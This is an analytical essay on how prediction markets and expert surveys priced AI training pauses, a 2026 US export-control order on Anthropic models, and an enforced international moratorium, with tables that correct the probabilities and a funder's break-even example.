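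A forecaster could have beaten the June price by reading OpenAI's safety policy. Forlini reports that the policy, called the Preparedness Framework, had committed the company to pausing development once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The forecaster could then have estimated how likely a model was to reach that threshold in 2026 and how likely OpenAI was to keep that commitment. Estimates of 40% and 50%, again only illustrative, give a 20% chance of a pause by this route alone, twice the market price. The first estimate depends on AI capabilities, which forecasters had often underestimated, and underestimating them here could make the political forecast too low as well.

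Prices jumped after the pauses. In June, the Kalshi price had implied a chance of about 1.5% a month that any of four companies would pause. On 10 October, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause in the remaining three weeks of the month at 40%. Some of this increase must reflect traders updating their beliefs. Some may be due to wording, because Anthropic had said on 31 August that a few high-risk environments were still paused, and the criteria of a loosely worded question might have been partly met before trading began. The post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced gives the 40% without any criteria, so readers can't tell how large a pause the traders expected.

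### An order that came three days late

In a LEAP survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's first public release for safety reasons. The experts' median was 25% for 2028 and 75% for 2034. If the deadlines fall at the end of those years, the experts' medians imply an annual chance of about 11% through 2028, 18% in 2029 and 2030, and 16% from 2031 to 2034.

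On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Orrery, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June and suspended access to it in response to the directive. The order did not meet LEAP's criterion because it came after the release, though it might have if it had been issued a few days earlier.

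A near miss of this kind is some evidence, though weaker than a Yes. It shows that an American government was willing to cut off access to a leading model within days of its release, which should raise estimates of the probability of a restriction before release. But panellists who expected a restriction only later had argued that governments usually regulate how AI is deployed and used, and the order fits that argument fairly well. They had also expected companies to restrain themselves in place of government action, and the August pauses can be read that way. The panellists who expected an early restriction had pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers under the European Union's AI Act that took effect in August.

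The order also seems to have been short-lived. In late June, Polymarket traders gave a 93% chance that access to Fable 5 would return by the end of August, and on 31 August Anthropic was again writing about customers who used it. In July, traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove another Anthropic model from public use in 2026. That is a high probability for a second such order within six months, but the market had only $10,400 of trading, so it is weak evidence. If a forecasting question is only about whether a government "restricts" a model, an order lasting some weeks counts the same as a permanent ban, though most people who plan around such forecasts would treat the two differently.

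### How much of each gap is wording

The table compares the events of 2026 with the wording of three questions, ignoring their deadlines.

| Event | Any safety pause (Kalshi) | All runs above a certain size (Metaculus) | Government restricts a release (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June | No | No | No, it followed the release |
| OpenAI's pause, August | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Anthropic's pause, August | Yes | No | No |
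| OpenAI's pause, September | Yes | Arguable | No |

OpenAI's August pause is a doubtful fit for the Metaculus wording. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones went ahead, which resembles a size limit, but it continued some training of Astra, its most capable model. The September pause comes closer to meeting the wording, although OpenAI defined it by model generation, not size. Anthropic chose what to pause based on risk.

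Of three pauses that count under the loose wording, anywhere from none to two would count under the strict one. A reasonable guess is that "all large runs" should get about a third of the probability of "any pause". The forecasts differed by more than that. Kalshi's price in June 2026 implied 1.5% a month, compared with 0.4% for the play-money copy of the Metaculus question in February 2025 and 0.04% or less for Metaculus in October 2025. On a log scale, a factor of three accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between Kalshi and the play-money price, but less than a third of the gap between Kalshi and Metaculus. The rest must come from news in the months between the forecasts, the inclusion of xAI in Kalshi's list, and differences between the platforms and their users.

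Forecasters gave roughly similar probabilities to voluntary and imposed pauses. Kalshi's 10% in June works out at 17% a year for a pause that a company chooses, and LEAP's answers work out at 11% a year for a restriction that a government orders. The comparison is loose because one question concerns training and the other release. By the end of September, the companies had paused three times, while the government's June order had not met LEAP's criterion.

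The gap in probability between an announcement and a binding rule is harder to estimate. The Metaculus forecast for membership of a treaty is 38% lower than the one for a signature, but a signature is already a formal act of state. A company can end a pause whenever it likes, and outsiders may not hear of it until afterwards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the August pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. An unverified pause of a day would count under Kalshi's wording, while Manifold's question requires a moratorium with enforcement that other governments can see.

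Metaculus forecasters once gave a 10% chance that three leading labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Weeks before the deadline, their estimate was 0.5%. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" as companies. Even with a later deadline, this would probably not have counted, because it involved two companies rather than the required three and the letter calls for a mechanism without committing anyone to a limit. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought agreement might be hard to reach.

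### Correcting the 23% for a moratorium

Manifold's 23% is a useful estimate to correct because the market's criteria are detailed and nearly every problem with low forecasts affects the estimate. The sizes of the corrections below are judgments, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Correction | Direction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months have passed | Down | Same hazard rate, 7.1 years left instead of 7.8 | 21% |
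| Distant political prices sit too close to 50% | Down | Log-odds multiplied by 1.45 to 1.73 | 9% to 13% |
| Comparable agreements are rare | Down | Log-odds averaged with those of 1% | 3% to 4% |
| Events since March 2026 | Up, probably | Odds multiplied by 1 to 3 | 3% to 10% |

The multipliers in the second row come from real-money markets, so the right multiplier for play-money markets may be smaller. Range compression in people's judgments would call for a correction of similar size, but the two corrections should not be combined, because the market slope already includes any compression in the traders' judgments.

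The 1% in the third row starts from the autonomous weapons example, where a treaty binding both the United States and Russia had an estimated probability of about 0.4% over five years. The longer period of seven years raises the estimate a little, as does the coalition route, which lets the United States act without China or Russia. But countries that halted frontier AI would give up far more than they would by renouncing one class of weapon, which lowers the estimate. Giving this reference class the same weight as the market affects the result more than anything else in the table.

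The last row covers the pauses, the June order and a change in what the companies ask for. In September OpenAI said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". If a year like this is three times as likely when a moratorium is coming as when it isn't, the odds of a moratorium triple. But if the LEAP forecasters who gave later dates are right that restraint by companies makes governments less likely to act, the odds should hardly change.

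Some of these corrections overlap or conflict. The second and third rows may both remove the same excess, and without the second the range is 5% to 13%. The general findings on low forecasts support lower numbers, but a lower number would have looked worse on Kalshi's contract, the only one of this kind on which something happened. Forecasters' record on AI progress also suggests higher numbers if faster progress brings more accidents of the kind that led to the pauses, but faster progress could equally make governments less willing to risk falling behind. The correction for faulty reasoning changes nothing here, because the 0.4% already includes it and it doesn't apply to a market price, which is not a calculation.

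This leaves 3% to 10% for an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033. At a constant hazard rate, the chance by the end of 2027 would be 0.5% to 1.6%. The true rate almost certainly varies over time. Governments would need time to negotiate, which lowers the figure for 2027, but a disaster much worse than the Hugging Face breach could raise it within weeks.

### Planning with a range

A funder can use a range like this if its decision is the same at both ends. Suppose a foundation could spend $1 million on methods for verifying a moratorium, and the work would be worth $50 million if a moratorium came into force by 2033 and nothing otherwise. The grant breaks even at a 2% chance, so it is worth making at both 3% and 10%. If the work would be worth only $15 million, the grant breaks even at 6.7%, so it is worth making at 10% but not at 3%. The foundation would then do better to pay for a closer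 look at the reference class than for another round of forecasts, since the choice of reference class moved the estimate most.

Single companies made three short, partial pauses in six weeks, so policymakers can plan on more without a forecast of a rare event. That is enough reason for policymakers to decide now who should be told of a pause, what evidence a company should provide and what happens to customers who depend on the model. These pauses are weak evidence about an enforced international halt. A brief delay to one product in one jurisdiction might satisfy LEAP's question, so its 50% should not be quoted as the chance that governments will ban advanced AI.

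Most of the confusion in these numbers would disappear if one group of forecasters answered a set of nested questions on the same day and with the same deadline. For example, they could estimate the chance that any leading lab pauses some training for at least two weeks, that it pauses all runs above a stated amount of computing power, that two labs do so at once, and that a government orders them to. If each question includes the conditions of the previous one, no answer can be higher than the one before it. A policymaker could then find the probability of the event that would change the policy, and see how much each added condition lowers the probability.
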